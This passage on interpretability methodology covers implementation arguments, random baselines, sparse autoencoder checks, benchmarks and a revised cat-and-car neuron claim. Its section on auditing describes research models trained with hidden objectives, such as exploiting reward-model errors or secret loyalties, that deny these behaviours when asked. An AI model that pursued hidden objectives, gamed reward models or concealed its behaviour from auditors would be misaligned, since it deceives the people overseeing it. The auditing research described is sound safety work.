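Philosophers had a similar argument about physical objects. In 1988, Hilary Putnam claimed that every ordinary object implements every finite-state automaton, an abstract machine that moves between a limited number of states according to fixed rules. Chalmers's *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) explains the argument with a rock and a machine that alternates between states A and B. Because the rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, we can divide the time from 12:00 to 12:07 into seven one-minute stages, and label all its physical states in the odd stages "A" and all those in the even stages "B". The rock then goes through ABABABA, as the machine does. John Searle similarly claimed that the wall behind him implements the word processor WordStar.

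Chalmers replies that to implement a machine with rules for states C and D, the rock would have to follow those rules if it were in those states, even if it never is. He then shows that, for machines that take no input, an object needs only a reliable clock and a dial that stays wherever someone sets it to meet this requirement.

Machines with inputs are harder to imitate, but he finds a trick for those too. Suppose a device always outputs 0 and also has a dial and a record of every input it has received. On the usual definition, this device implements a machine that tests whether each number is prime and then outputs 0 regardless. Each possible input history leaves a different record, so someone can assign the right state of the prime tester to each one. Sutter and colleagues' map uses the network's activations in much the same way.

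Chalmers therefore adds that the machine's state must have several parts, each corresponding to a separate region of the object, and that the parts must affect one another as the rules specify. An object could still meet these conditions trivially if every part recorded everything about all the others. But an object with three parts would triple in size at every step, and after 100 steps would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as large.

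Chalmers's requirement that variables correspond to separate regions would exclude Sutter and colleagues' complicated maps, which mix all the neurons in a layer before dividing the result into variables. He warned that the structure disappears if an arbitrary map of the whole system may determine each variable. But he also worried that his requirement was too strict, because computers sometimes move a value around in memory. It would probably be much too strict for neural networks, since many neurons can represent one thing together.

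Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, does not accept the reply and defends a weaker version of Putnam's result, in which an open physical system goes through the states of one particular run of a program. Chalmers grants that an object can match a single run, but denies that this amounts to implementing the machine. He also accepts that most objects implement more than one machine, and considers this harmless as long as they don't implement every machine. Shagrir argues that objects implementing several machines are a problem for the idea that running the right computation is enough to have a mind. They seem less troubling for a claim about how a network adds, because a network can follow an abstract algorithm and a more specific one at the same time.

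### Ways to choose between explanations

Researchers could allow only simple maps, such as linear ones. In Pythia, linear maps matched the algorithm well only once the model had learned the task, and their success roughly followed the model's accuracy. This makes them more believable than maps that work as well on random weights as on trained ones. But allowing only linear maps assumes something about how the network stores information, which is part of what researchers want to find out. In the networks that do modular multiplication, a familiar tool made an orderly procedure look messy because it took the numbers in the wrong order. Restricting the maps could hide a real mechanism in the same way.

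A better test is whether an explanation predicts the results of new interventions. The map for untrained models failed this test when the names changed. Zhong and colleagues' explanation passed a version of it, because the pizza formula predicted where a network would fail if it lost all but one circle.

If several explanations still fit, people might prefer one for its explanatory virtues, such as simplicity, precision and breadth. Méloux and colleagues doubt that simplicity is enough. They found that it didn't single out one explanation in their networks, and they ask whether we should reject an entirely different explanation because it uses one more neuron. Their doubt seems right when the difference in simplicity is small.

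Simplicity is a more useful test of an explanation if it counts the map as well as the algorithm, because when a short algorithm comes with an enormous map, the map may be doing the calculation. Sutter and colleagues needed a map with eight layers to get nearly perfect matches throughout Pythia's training, but one or two layers were enough once the model was well trained. This drop is evidence that training had made the relevant information easier to use. But they say there is no principled way to decide how much extra complexity a better match is worth. Researchers debated the same question about probes, small networks used to read information from a model's activations, and never settled it.

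Others would accept several explanations. Méloux and colleagues note that people who only want to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation. This is reasonable as long as the explanations agree about everything those people care about, but risky if they plan to use the network on unfamiliar inputs, where the explanations may disagree. Some explanations are also incompatible. A neuron can belong to both a clock and McCracken and colleagues' abstract algorithm, but if the network's later steps depend on whether both inputs are on, it is wrong to say that they depend on whether at least one is.

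### What source code fixes

CompCert's source code specifies the compiler's parts and what each one does, so people don't have to search for a map that makes a description fit. Leroy, for instance, could get the match between registers and variables from the compiler's own register assignment. Someone could also find a strange map under which CompCert multiplies by 8 using Fourier transforms, but nobody would take it seriously, given the source code.

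A compiled program also has several true descriptions, from the C source through CompCert's eight intermediate languages to the assembly code. Leroy's proofs connect them, so we know they describe the same behaviour. With source code, everyone knows which intended description to test, though that description can still be false, as the faulty rule for dividing by 8 showed. The developers of an LLM have no source code for its learned procedure, so they have to propose both a description and a map between it and the network.

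### What would settle the matter

For a particular network, researchers could settle much of this by writing down rival procedures at the same level of detail and limiting the complexity of the map between each procedure and the network before seeing any results. They would then test the network on inputs and interventions for which the procedures give different results, including some not used to fit the maps. If only one procedure matched the network's behavior, they would have good reason to say that the network follows it at that level of detail. Zhong and colleagues came close to this with the clock and pizza procedures, though they had only two main candidates and a task that people understand completely.

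For LLMs, it would help to know whether the number of surviving explanations shrinks as researchers add tests. Méloux and colleagues say that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in large models should show why. If the number shrank towards one, the many explanations they found would mostly reflect weak tests and tiny tasks. If many explanations survived however good the tests were, the network might be like classical mechanics, which has two formulations that posit different underlying things but predict the same motions. People could then claim only what the surviving explanations have in common. For example, a researcher who couldn't tell whether a network used the clock or the pizza algorithm could still correctly report that it arranges the numbers in a circle.

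## Would the methods notice if a mechanism claim were false?

A report that a network arranges numbers in a circle is worth little if the researcher's method would have shown a circle in any network. Lopes and colleagues faced a similar question about Alive2, so they tested it on known compiler bugs. Interpretability researchers can likewise test their methods on networks whose mechanisms they already know and on networks that have learned nothing.

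Both tests matter, because the value of a positive result depends on a ratio:

odds after = odds before × (share of true claims confirmed) / (share of false claims confirmed)

Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and the method confirms 80% of true claims. If it also confirms 60% of false ones, confirmation raises the probability that the claim is true from 50% to only 57%. If it confirms 5% of false ones, the probability rises to 94%.

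### The Donkey Kong transistor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried the standard methods of neuroscience on the MOS 6502, a chip found in early home computers and games consoles. Computer science students learn how such a chip works, so it was easy to tell whether the methods gave the right answer. Others had already photographed the chip under a microscope, worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect, and written a simulation accurate enough to run old video games. Jonas and Kording used Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

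Neuroscientists often study what an animal can no longer do after damage to part of its brain. Jonas and Kording did the equivalent by forcing each transistor permanently on, one at a time, and checking whether each game still drew its first picture.

| Games that failed to start | Transistors |
|---|---|
| All three | 1,560 |
| Two | 200 |
| One | 186 |
| None | about 1,565 |

The experiment showed that Donkey Kong needs certain transistors, but not that those transistors specialise in Donkey Kong. Jonas and Kording say it would be grossly misleading to conclude from these results alone that 186 transistors specialise in particular games, or that one of them is a "Donkey Kong transistor". The transistors belong to adders and other simple circuits that any program can use. A game can start with one of these circuits broken if it doesn't need that circuit before its first picture, so testing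 a fourth game might have produced a quite different list.

Recording the transistors was no more helpful. Some switched more often after the chip drew a pixel of a certain brightness, as a neuron might respond to bright light, but Jonas and Kording knew that the ones they picked out had no direct connection with brightness. They also tried Granger causality, which tests whether past activity in one region helps predict later activity in another. It correctly showed that the chip's registers affect the accumulator, where the chip keeps the results of arithmetic, but when the chip ran Pitfall, it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers.

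### Networks compiled from a program

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that produces neural networks. People write a short program in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to what the layers of a transformer can do, and Tracr computes weights that carry out the program. Because the weights come from the program rather than from training, people know the network's mechanism from the start.

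One of their programs calculates, at each position in a text, what fraction of the letters so far are x. It takes two steps, shown here for the text "xacx":

| | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1: is this letter an x? | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Step 2: average of step 1 so far | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Tracr turns the first step into a layer of neurons and the second into an attention layer. The network keeps 14 numbers at each position. Twelve describe the input, one holds the result of the first step, and one holds the result of the second. Researchers can therefore check whether a method finds the right numbers and the right layers. The network also has two layers that do nothing, because Tracr's transformers always alternate between the two kinds of layer. A method that assigned a function to either of these layers would be wrong.

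Trained networks are rarely this tidy. They often represent more features than they have neurons by having features share neurons, which researchers call superposition. A method that assumes a separate number for every variable could get every Tracr network right and still fail on an LLM. Lindner and colleagues made some of their networks more realistic by training them to do the same computation with fewer numbers. These networks dropped unnecessary variables and stored the less important ones in shared space.

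*InterpBench* (2024) is a collection of 86 small transformers trained to follow known circuits, including circuits that Tracr produced. The paper uses them to compare methods for finding circuits. ACDC, which tests connections one at a time and discards those that hardly affect the output, identified the true circuits substantially better than two versions of subnetwork probing, an older method. It had no clear advantage over a method that estimates the importance of connections from gradients, the slopes also used in training.

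Each of these transformers has only one circuit, whereas an LLM does many things at once. *InterpBench* argues that a method that fails on such small networks won't give faithful results on large ones either. This is a good reason to reject methods that fail the benchmark, but a method that passes might still fail on an LLM.

### Models with something to hide

Developers can test these methods by training an LLM to have a hidden objective and asking other people to find it, though nobody can build an LLM whose whole mechanism is known in advance. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit the errors of reward models, the systems that score an LLM's answers during training, and gave it to four teams who didn't know about the objective. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only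 send the model prompts, did not. The successful teams used interpretability, but they also searched the training data and tried unusual prompts, so their success can't be credited to interpretability alone.

AI agents can now do similar work. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that attempted a challenge that human teams had tried earlier. The agent used interpretability tools to hypothesize that the model recommended bottled water too often, then tested this and found that it did.

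For larger comparisons, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained the 56 models in *AuditBench*, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to one side in geopolitics. The models don't admit to these behaviours when asked. An AI agent then investigated them with various tools. The most effective tools used other models to write a wide range of prompts, so the agent learned most from the models' behaviour.

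Looking inside a model helps uncover some secrets. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) includes models that have information about the user's gender but refuse to reveal it. During the refusal, interpretability methods picked up strong signals for "female" inside the model. *Activation Oracles* (2025) presents LLMs trained to answer questions about another model's activations. They beat earlier methods that use a model's internals on all three secret-keeping tasks, though on one task their accuracy was only 59%, against 52%. The best method that used only prompts was very simple, and had the model continue a message beginning "The secret is" as if the user were writing it. The oracles matched or beat this method on only two of the three tasks.

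A method's score also depends on how the researchers planted the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues found that behaviours were easier to detect when the models had learned them from made-up documents than from demonstrations. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) used behaviours planted in several ways to test four methods that rely on a model's internals. Mostly, no way of planting a behaviour consistently made it the easiest to detect, because the ranking changed with the behaviour, the method and the type of model. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) therefore considers it unclear whether success in these audits carries over to behaviours that nobody planted.

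Another reason not to treat such an audit as a test of mechanism claims is that Marks and colleagues knew what objective they had trained into their model, but not how its weights produced the behaviour. They could confirm that a team had found the objective, but couldn't have confirmed the team's account of the circuit that carried it out.

An auditor who expects flaws may report them even in a model that has none. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) guards against this by pairing models with planted flaws with clean versions. The auditor, GPT-6 Astra, can run calculations and request a model's predictions but can't see its weights. The researchers checked beforehand that flawed and clean models answer in the same form, so that an error message couldn't reveal the flaw. They also read every request in which GPT-6 Astra appeared to look inside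 the tool instead of querying the model.

### Splitting activations into features

Superposition makes single neurons hard to interpret, though some researchers still work with them. Sparse autoencoders, the tool that disappointed DeepMind's team, are meant to separate the features that share a layer's neurons. They write the layer's list of activations, **x**, as a sum of a few directions from a large collection:

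**x** ≈ z₁**d**₁ + z₂**d**₂ + z₃**d**₃ + …

Each direction **d** is itself a list of numbers and represents one candidate feature. Each *z* gives the strength of a feature and is never negative. The standard training objective is to make this score as low as possible:

(size of the error)² + λ · (z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

The first part rewards an accurate copy of the activations. The second, weighted by λ, rewards using few features and keeping their activations small. Other versions instead limit how many features can be active.

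A layer with two neurons might represent three features, with French in the direction (1, 0), law in (0, 1) and sport in (0.6, 0.8). If the activations are (3, 4), the autoencoder could describe them exactly as either 3 of French plus 4 of law, or 5 of sport. The strengths add up to 7 in the first description and 5 in the second, so the training objective favours sport, which is the wrong answer if the text is a French contract.

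Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether this happens on a larger scale. They made artificial activations, each a list of 100 numbers, by adding up about 20 features from a known set of 3,200. When all the features were equally common, one of four types of autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them. The other three types recovered almost none, and one found only 3 of the 3,200. But those three autoencoders still reproduced about 67% of the variation in the activations, which researchers would normally consider reasonably good.

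In a more realistic version, some features were much rarer than others. The best type of autoencoder then recovered 43% of the features, and the other three types recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them common ones. An autoencoder can evidently copy activations well without finding the features that produced them.

### Interpreting networks that have learned nothing

Researchers don't have a list of a real LLM's true features, so they often judge an autoencoder by how easily people or other LLMs can describe the features it finds. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) checked whether good descriptions depend on the network having learned anything. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights, and on copies that couldn't predict text because their weights had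 been replaced with random numbers.

The researchers picked 100 features from each autoencoder. An LLM looked at texts that activated a feature and wrote a description of it. The LLM then used the description to judge whether the words marked in other examples were ones that activated the feature. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained network and its random copies overlapped, but in the smallest, the random copies scored relatively low.

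A random network can produce such features because it still responds to its input. If "Tuesday" always enters the network as the same numbers, random weights will turn those numbers into a fairly recognisable pattern, and the autoencoder may learn a feature for that pattern. To test this, Heap and colleagues gave each word new random numbers every time it appeared, and the scores fell almost to chance.

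Heap and colleagues also measured how many different words activated each feature. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as we would expect if the network were building more abstract ideas. In the random networks, features mostly still responded to only one word or a few. "Responds to Tuesday" may correctly describe a feature, but it is little evidence of anything the network learned. The researchers conclude only that the description scores are not enough to show that autoencoders work on trained models, not that autoencoders fail on them.

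Korznikov and colleagues tried the reverse. They used activations from trained LLMs and made part of the autoencoder random. In one version, each feature's direction could move no more than about 37 degrees from a random starting point. They report these results for fully trained and partly random autoencoders:

| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
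| Detecting a known concept | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact but not others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

In the last test, researchers might copy feature strengths for Tokyo into a sentence about Paris. The edit succeeds if the model then places Paris in Japan but still says Parisians speak French.

The table slightly understates how good the autoencoders are, because training can still improve a direction that can move 37 degrees substantially. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the score for changing facts was only 0.57 to 0.62, so training the directions helped.

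### A dead salmon and a random BERT

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and analysed the data with the usual methods. Parts of the salmon's brain seemed to respond to human emotions. A scan divides a brain into thousands of small regions, and researchers test each one. If they run 1,000 tests where there is nothing to find, about 50 will pass the usual 5% threshold by chance.

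Méloux and colleagues, who had earlier counted the explanations that fit small networks, ran a similar test on BERT, an older language model from Google, in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025). They trained probes to read from BERT's activations whether a film review was positive. In every layer, the probes did much better than guessing, but not significantly better than probes trained on copies of BERT with random weights. The activations of a random copy still carry traces of words such as "awful", which may be all a probe needs.

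Their proposed test counts how often a random network does at least as well as the trained one:

p = (1 + random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + random networks tested)

With 100 random networks, *p* is 1/101, or about 0.01, if none of them matches the trained network. If seven do, *p* is 8/101, or about 0.08. Researchers can get *p* below the usual threshold of 0.05 with only 20 random networks, and some versions of the test take no longer than a single run of the model.

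The paper also tests claims that language models store a map of the world. In a small Pythia model, the numbers that represent place names before the first layer already account for about 45% of the variation in the places' latitude and longitude. After passing through layers with random weights, they still account for about 38%. The trained layers did only slightly better than the random ones. A researcher who compared the model only with pure guessing would credit its layers with a map that was largely present before the first layer.

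### A swap that works for the wrong reason

Random networks won't reveal every mistake. In 2023, Makelov and colleagues showed that swapping activations, usually considered a strong test, can appear to confirm a false hypothesis. A network with three hidden units is enough to see how:

h₁ = x

h₂ = 0

h₃ = x

y = 2h₂ + h₃

This network copies its input to its output through *h*₃. The first unit also holds the input, but nothing uses its value. The second unit could affect the output, but its value is always zero.

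Suppose a researcher believes that the network stores its number in the sum h₁ + h₂, which is a direction like those in an autoencoder. They test this by running the network on 2 and on 6, then repeating the first run with the value of the sum copied from the second. The sum must rise from 2 to 6, and moving along the direction changes both units equally, so each rises by 2.

| | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | y |
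|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run on 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Run on 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Run on 2 with the sum copied from 6 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 6 |

The output changes to 6, as the hypothesis predicts, and the prediction holds for any other pair of numbers. Ablation also seems to confirm the hypothesis, since reducing the sum to zero by subtracting 1 from each unit gives an output of 2 × (−1) + 2, or 0. Yet the hypothesis is false, because the network's ordinary answers come entirely from *h*₃. The swap worked by using the information in a unit that doesn't affect the output to switch on a unit that is normally off.

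The researcher could discover the mistake by copying the units separately. Copying *h*₁ or *h*₂ from the run on 6 leaves the output at 2, while copying *h*₃ changes it to 6. Another warning sign is that *h*₂ reached 2 during the swap, although it is zero on every real input. A program that searches a large network for directions with strong effects has many such combinations to choose from.

Ablation can also miss a part that matters. In an example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, two units each copy an input of 0 or 1, and the network outputs 1 if either unit is on. Removing one unit changes nothing because the other still turns the output on when the input is 1, so a researcher who removed them one at a time might decide that neither does anything. Forcing either unit on when the input is 0 changes the output to 1, which shows that both can affect the output. Such backups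 are much harder to find in a large network, where they may operate only on certain inputs.

### What defenders can say

Defenders of interpretability can reply that many of these failures are specific to one tool or one way of scoring it. One of the four types of autoencoder recovered nearly all the features in the simpler artificial test, and Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticising the usual measures, not autoencoders in general. Heap and colleagues mention earlier studies in which trained networks clearly did better than random ones. In one, description scores distinguished trained single-layer transformers from random ones. In another, autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in networks trained on chess games than in random networks.

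Méloux and colleagues answer that the repairs so far, such as limiting the power of probes and adding random baselines, are mostly statistical controls that researchers introduced one tool at a time. They want everyone to use such controls from the start. This seems sensible, since researchers usually discovered that a tool needed a control only after the tool had become popular. Controls are becoming more common, and researchers have little excuse for omitting them because random networks are easy to make.

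A better defence is that researchers can do experiments on artefacts that they can't do on brains. Jonas and Kording limited themselves to complete games because neuroscientists can't make an animal's brain run a simple program of their choice. They say that damaging transistors would have told them more if they had controlled the code the chip was running. An engineer could run the same addition repeatedly and look for the transistors it needs. Lindsey and colleagues did something much like this when they recorded Claude 3.5 Haiku on 10,000 sums. Researchers can also make as many random copies of a network as they like.

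But full access doesn't help a researcher who chooses the wrong experiment. In the three-unit network, the researcher could see and change everything and still reach a false conclusion.

### Checks for a mechanism claim

These failures suggest some checks for a claim about a network's mechanism:

1. The method has found known mechanisms of a similar kind, preferably in networks where features share neurons.
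2. The same analysis gives clearly weaker results on random copies of the network. If the method has to learn something, as an autoencoder does, it also beats a partly random version of itself.
3. Swaps still work when researchers change the parts separately and keep activations within their normal range. Researchers force parts on as well as removing them.
4. The claim correctly predicts what happens on tasks that played no role in forming it.
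5. The researchers report how many neurons, features or directions they searched, and allow for the results that chance would produce.

A claim that Jonas and Kording had found a "Donkey Kong transistor" would probably fail the fourth check if someone loaded another game. Nanda and colleagues' claim about addition by rotation does well on the third check, because they removed the frequencies that should matter and, separately, those that shouldn't. Lindsey and colleagues' claim about 36 + 59 does well on the fourth, because the feature they found in sums also helped predict the year in a journal citation. Their experiment with opposites and synonyms is weaker on the third, because they pushed the synonym features far above their normal strength.

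No claim about a large LLM can fully pass the first check yet. Compiled networks have known mechanisms, but they are tiny. People know the objectives planted in some larger models, but not the mechanisms.

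## The neuron for cats and cars: a mechanism claim revised after six years

In 2020, Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues described an artificial neuron that responded to both cats and cars. Many researchers took it as a sign that networks pack unrelated things together. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and his colleagues had misread the evidence. The network had not changed in those six years, and researchers could inspect all of its weights throughout.

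### What the researchers saw

The neuron is in InceptionV1, a network that Google researchers built in 2014 to recognise what is in a photograph. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* gives its number as 4e:55. The 2020 paper *Zoom In* called it "one neuron that responds to cat faces, fronts of cars, and cat legs" (quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*).

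OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons in artificial neural networks* describes two tools that researchers commonly use to find out what such a neuron responds to. With feature visualisation, a program repeatedly adjusts an image to make the neuron fire more strongly. With dataset examples, researchers search a large collection for the photographs that make it fire most. They still have to decide what the pictures have in common, and the pictures don't show what later neurons do with the signal.

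Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several things that seem unrelated. According to AISafety.info, the usual interpretation of the neuron for cats and cars is that the two shared no underlying feature, as far as anyone could tell, and the neuron just happened to respond to both.

Whether things seem unrelated depends partly on what the observer knows. In a comment on the post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a reader imagines people who don't know about entropy examining a meter that measures it. The reading rises when a system gets warmer and also when two separate gases mix. They conclude that the meter must be polysemantic, although it measures only entropy.

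### Why researchers turned away from neurons

The leading explanation of polysemantic neurons was superposition, in which features share neurons. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives an example. Neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean cat, 1 and 3 might mean chair, and 2 and 3 might mean bread. Someone who looked only at neuron 1 would see it respond to both cats and chairs without knowing why.

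Three neurons make only three pairs, so this network gains nothing, but 1,000 neurons make 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs. The drawback is interference. If a cat and a chair appear together, all three neurons fire, and their activity doesn't reveal whether there is also bread. Superposition therefore works best for concepts that rarely occur together.

It also had to explain why some neurons are easy to understand, such as the ones in InceptionV1 that detect curves. *Toy Models of Superposition* proposes two opposing forces. Some networks have a privileged basis, meaning that something in their design encourages concepts to line up with single neurons. Superposition encourages concepts to spread across several neurons instead.

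If a network does this, it could have combined its concepts in many almost equally good ways. A researcher who found cats and cars in one neuron would then learn almost nothing about how the network processes either. Cammarata compares such a network to a knot that people have to untie before they can study it. In practice, researchers usually do this by studying a sparse autoencoder's features instead of the neurons. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) describes polysemantic neurons as a significant barrier to the original attempt to reverse engineer InceptionV1, and applies sparse autoencoders to the network's early layers.

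The replacement also had problems. By 2024 and 2025, according to Astral Codex Ten, different teams mapping the same model's features were getting different results. A feature that researchers labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection to religion.

### A V shape

Cammarata went back to the grid of cat and car images, which he had seen hundreds of times, and spent a few seconds wondering what single thing the neuron might detect. In a passage that the blogger thezvi quotes, he concludes that "it's not a cat and car neuron, it's a V-shape neuron". A cat's pointed face has this shape, and so does the front of a car seen at an angle.

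The neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, HeadTopics reports. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* also lists fox faces and V-shaped flames. Round shapes inhibit the neuron. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it doesn't fire for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

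Some of these images are more useful as evidence than others. A neuron for cats and cars would also not respond to dobermanns and snails, so those two fit both interpretations. A fox is somewhat like a cat, and a bullet train is somewhat like a car. The pool table and the flames are better evidence for the V shape, because nobody would have predicted them from the 2020 description.

Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October. According to HeadTopics, the new version says the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is the feature they share. This claim is weaker than the original. If the neuron detects only V shapes, a bare V on a white background should activate it as much as a cat's face with the same outline. If it also responds to fur or headlights, the V explains why the same neuron responds to both cats and cars but doesn't fully describe what it detects.

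InceptionV1 has more than a hundred neurons that each detect a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects, according to another passage that thezvi quotes. If others confirm this, the V-shape neuron would be less of a special case, and people who tried to label each neuron with an object would have misread the whole group in the same way.

### Neurons that branch out

The essay's more general explanation is recursive generalisation. A neuron first detects one thing, then related things, then things related to those. One language-model neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

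Cammarata took part in the 2021 research on CLIP, an OpenAI image model, and traces the idea to that work. One of CLIP's neurons responds to a picture of a spider, the written word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. The researchers decided that these different inputs belonged together, and OpenAI described such neurons as evidence of abstraction.

Every image that excites a V-shape neuron should contain a V. Under recursive generalisation, a neuron can respond to a chain of things whose first and last members may have nothing in common. This idea applies more widely but is harder to refute, since an ingenious person can connect almost any two things in a few steps. Researchers can test a proposed chain by watching the neuron during training, because it should respond to each link before the thing that link leads to. If "do it yourself" had excited the neuron before "diy" did, the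 proposed history would be wrong. Cammarata says he has now watched neurons grow and that the idea holds up everywhere he has looked.

He also found a neuron that looked arbitrary at first. It mostly responded to "pr", but it also fired for some Bengali and for some web addresses in Base64, a code that turns data into letters and digits. As thezvi quotes him, the addresses also contained "pr" words once decoded. This is quite strong evidence, because anyone can decode the addresses and check.

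### A circuit that nobody could find again

*Zoom In* also presented a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. Olah and Cammarata thought the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says no later neuron reads that combination of dog neurons. He also says he never saw another such circuit and knows of no other published example.

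This may be a more serious problem for the 2020 account than the V shape, because storing information about cars in dog neurons is useful only if another part of the network can retrieve it. The researchers had seen the incoming connections and assumed that the network used the result. They could have looked for the outgoing connections, which were in the same set of weights.

Cammarata blames InceptionV1's confusing later layers on problems with its architecture, made worse by weak tools. He retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, adding improvements that other researchers had developed to help deep layers learn. Almost no neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, but he says 99% to 100% are in the new version.

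The improvement alone doesn't show that superposition was absent from the original. A better design might let a network use its neurons more efficiently, so that it no longer needs to combine unrelated concepts. But Cammarata trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and says even the small ones were broadly readable. They used broader categories, such as one car neuron for many kinds of car, rather than combining unrelated things. If superposition is what networks do when they run short of neurons, it should have appeared in these small versions.

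### 1.7%, 70% and 90%

Cammarata reports a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba. The audit counted poles, the positive and negative ends of a neuron's activity. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job (often with small related offshoots), about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

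The two percentages aren't comparable, as thezvi points out. Hindustan Times reports a closer comparison, in which Cammarata returned to GPT-2 XL, the model in the 2023 project, and studied a random sample of 500 neurons with modern AI tools.

| Result | Model | What researchers counted |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (2023) | GPT-2 XL | Neurons they could interpret |
| About 70% (2026) | GPT-2 XL | Neurons with one main meaning |
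| About 90% (2026) | Qwen3-32B | Poles with one main job |

The sample is large enough, since a result of 70% from 500 random neurons has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. The first two rows show that most of the increase comes from better tools, a different standard for success, or both, rather than from newer models being tidier, because GPT-2 XL's weights haven't changed. The figures don't show how much each contributed.

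Counting poles instead of neurons can also raise the percentage. If a neuron has one job when its activity is positive and an unrelated job when it is negative, both of its poles are clean, but the neuron as a whole has two jobs.

Nanda, of Google DeepMind, objects that the essay's definition of a single meaning is too loose. According to IBTimes UK, several of its examples still look polysemantic to him, and he called the work "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He also doubts that people can be sure they have found everything a neuron does.

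Cammarata had partly anticipated the objection about definitions. He says the percentages depend on how many weak activations people count and on what they regard as one thing. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also activates weakly on stories about other voyages and about steam engines, and whether this is one job or several is partly a matter of taste. He says he included a rough number mainly because early readers felt lost without one. He would rather ask why the things share a neuron, which an audit that only counts jobs doesn't explain.

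### What the technical paper measured

On 10 November, a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reported tests that depend less on subjective judgment. The paper studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many groups of neurons, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token.

They first tested how many neurons matter at a time by setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations to zero in each run. The model's loss rose by 2.9%. If the average loss had been 2, it would have risen to 2.058, which is like lowering the probability of the right token from 13.5% to 12.8%. Different neurons are weak on different tokens, so the result doesn't mean that 92.2% of the neurons could be removed permanently. It also doesn't show that people can interpret the remaining activations, since a neuron with two unrelated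 functions could also be weakly active most of the time.

Tigges and colleagues then grouped each neuron's activity into modes by computational role, meaning which earlier neurons drove it and which later ones used its output. Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. Whether a neuron has one role is a different question from whether the texts that excite it look alike, and arguably a better one for understanding the mechanism. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

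AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron. In one of several tests of these descriptions, the detection test, another model read a description and predicted whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the comparison passages were random text.

Suppose half the passages make the neuron fire and half are random. Guessing would score 50%. If a neuron responded to two equally common things and the description mentioned only one, the score would be about 75%, so 95% is good evidence that descriptions seldom miss half of what a neuron does. But they could easily miss something rare. One neuron in the paper responds to Colorado and, in rare cases, to tornadoes. The description "Colorado" would score almost perfectly without mentioning tornadoes. An overly broad description, such as "places in the western United States", would also do well, because few random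 passages mention any such place.

Simulation is a harder test. The researchers removed a neuron, which damaged the model's predictions, and then replaced its strong activations with ones that a model had predicted, token by token, from the description. They calculated

recovery = damage undone by the simulation / most damage that could be undone

and got 73%. Suppose removing a neuron raised the loss by 0.010, and the best possible replacement could undo 0.008 of this. A recovery of 73% would then undo 0.0058, or 58% of the total damage. The figure therefore doesn't mean that the descriptions explain 73% of the model, or even 73% of everything a neuron does.

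The descriptions also helped people write texts that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. Because people hadn't used these texts to form the descriptions, the successful predictions show that each of these descriptions names something that strongly excites its neuron, though the neuron may have other functions too.

Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are in the top or bottom 3%, and that descriptions work best for these strong activations. The descriptions are therefore useful for learning what a neuron mainly does, but someone looking for a rare, dangerous behaviour would also want to know about the weaker activations.

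### One model and twenty-three

All the paper's sparsity results come from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a pseudonymous post of 28 November on the forum LessWrong, reports a similar test on 23 open models. The test allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons each model had to keep.

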